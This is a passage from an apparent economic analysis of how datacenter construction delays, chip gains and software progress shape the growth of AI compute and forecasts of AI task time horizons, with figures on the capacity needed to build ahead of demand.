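The proportional rule can also be used to convert the simple model's results into time horizons. With *g* = 1, lengthening the construction delay from one year to two cuts the growth rate of compute by a quarter. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double about every nine months.

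The dates of the milestones are less reliable than the general pattern. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much past one month of work, because AI may by then be automating much of AI research. A one-month time horizon also would not mean that people could hand every month-long project to AI, because some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more (METR 2026).

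Errors in measuring the time horizon matter much less. METR (2026) estimates that one change to its statistical method would lower the 50 percent time horizon by 10 to 15 percent. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that would delay a milestone by less than two months.

### Software progress

The simple model counts only chips and leaves out the roughly threefold yearly gain from better algorithms.

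Software progress softens a construction limit less if it depends on growth in compute. In the example with 20 GW a year and chips improving by 43 percent, compute growth slows from 95 percent in the first year to 59 percent in the third. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates can be added, that is a 31 percent slowdown. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, the combined growth of compute and software slows by only 12 percent. If software progress depends on experiments that need compute, and slows in step with compute, the combined growth also slows by 31 percent.

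Whitfill and colleagues assume the second case. In their main model, neither human nor AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, which rules out runaway software progress on a fixed number of chips. In another version, where human researchers contribute, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, if the number of researchers keeps growing at its old rate. That version doesn't include a sudden abundance of AI researchers, the possibility that matters most for the software loop.

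### Building ahead of demand

The delay equation also assumes that builders respond only to the compute already running. If they correctly forecast demand two years ahead and start early, new sites open when customers need them and the growth rate returns to *g*, its value without a delay.

They pay for this by having far more capacity under construction. With steady growth:

*capacity under construction ÷ capacity in operation = e^(rD) − 1*

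At a growth rate of 0.43 and a two-year delay, the industry has 1.3 GW under construction for every gigawatt in operation. At a growth rate of 1, it needs 6.4 GW. Starting from 30 GW in operation, that is about 190 GW under construction, or roughly $2 trillion of buildings and electrical systems, excluding chips.

Individual companies already build this far ahead. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate program was running 0.3 GW of the more than 9 GW projected for 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But Stargate was starting from almost nothing, and the whole industry would find it much harder to sustain that ratio of projected to running capacity. Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. Fabbri and colleagues note that in time-to-build models, construction delays can amplify the economic swings that follow a change in technology.

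A breakthrough in chip design is especially hard to plan for, and with a two-year construction delay, any extra sites started in response to it wouldn't open until the third year.
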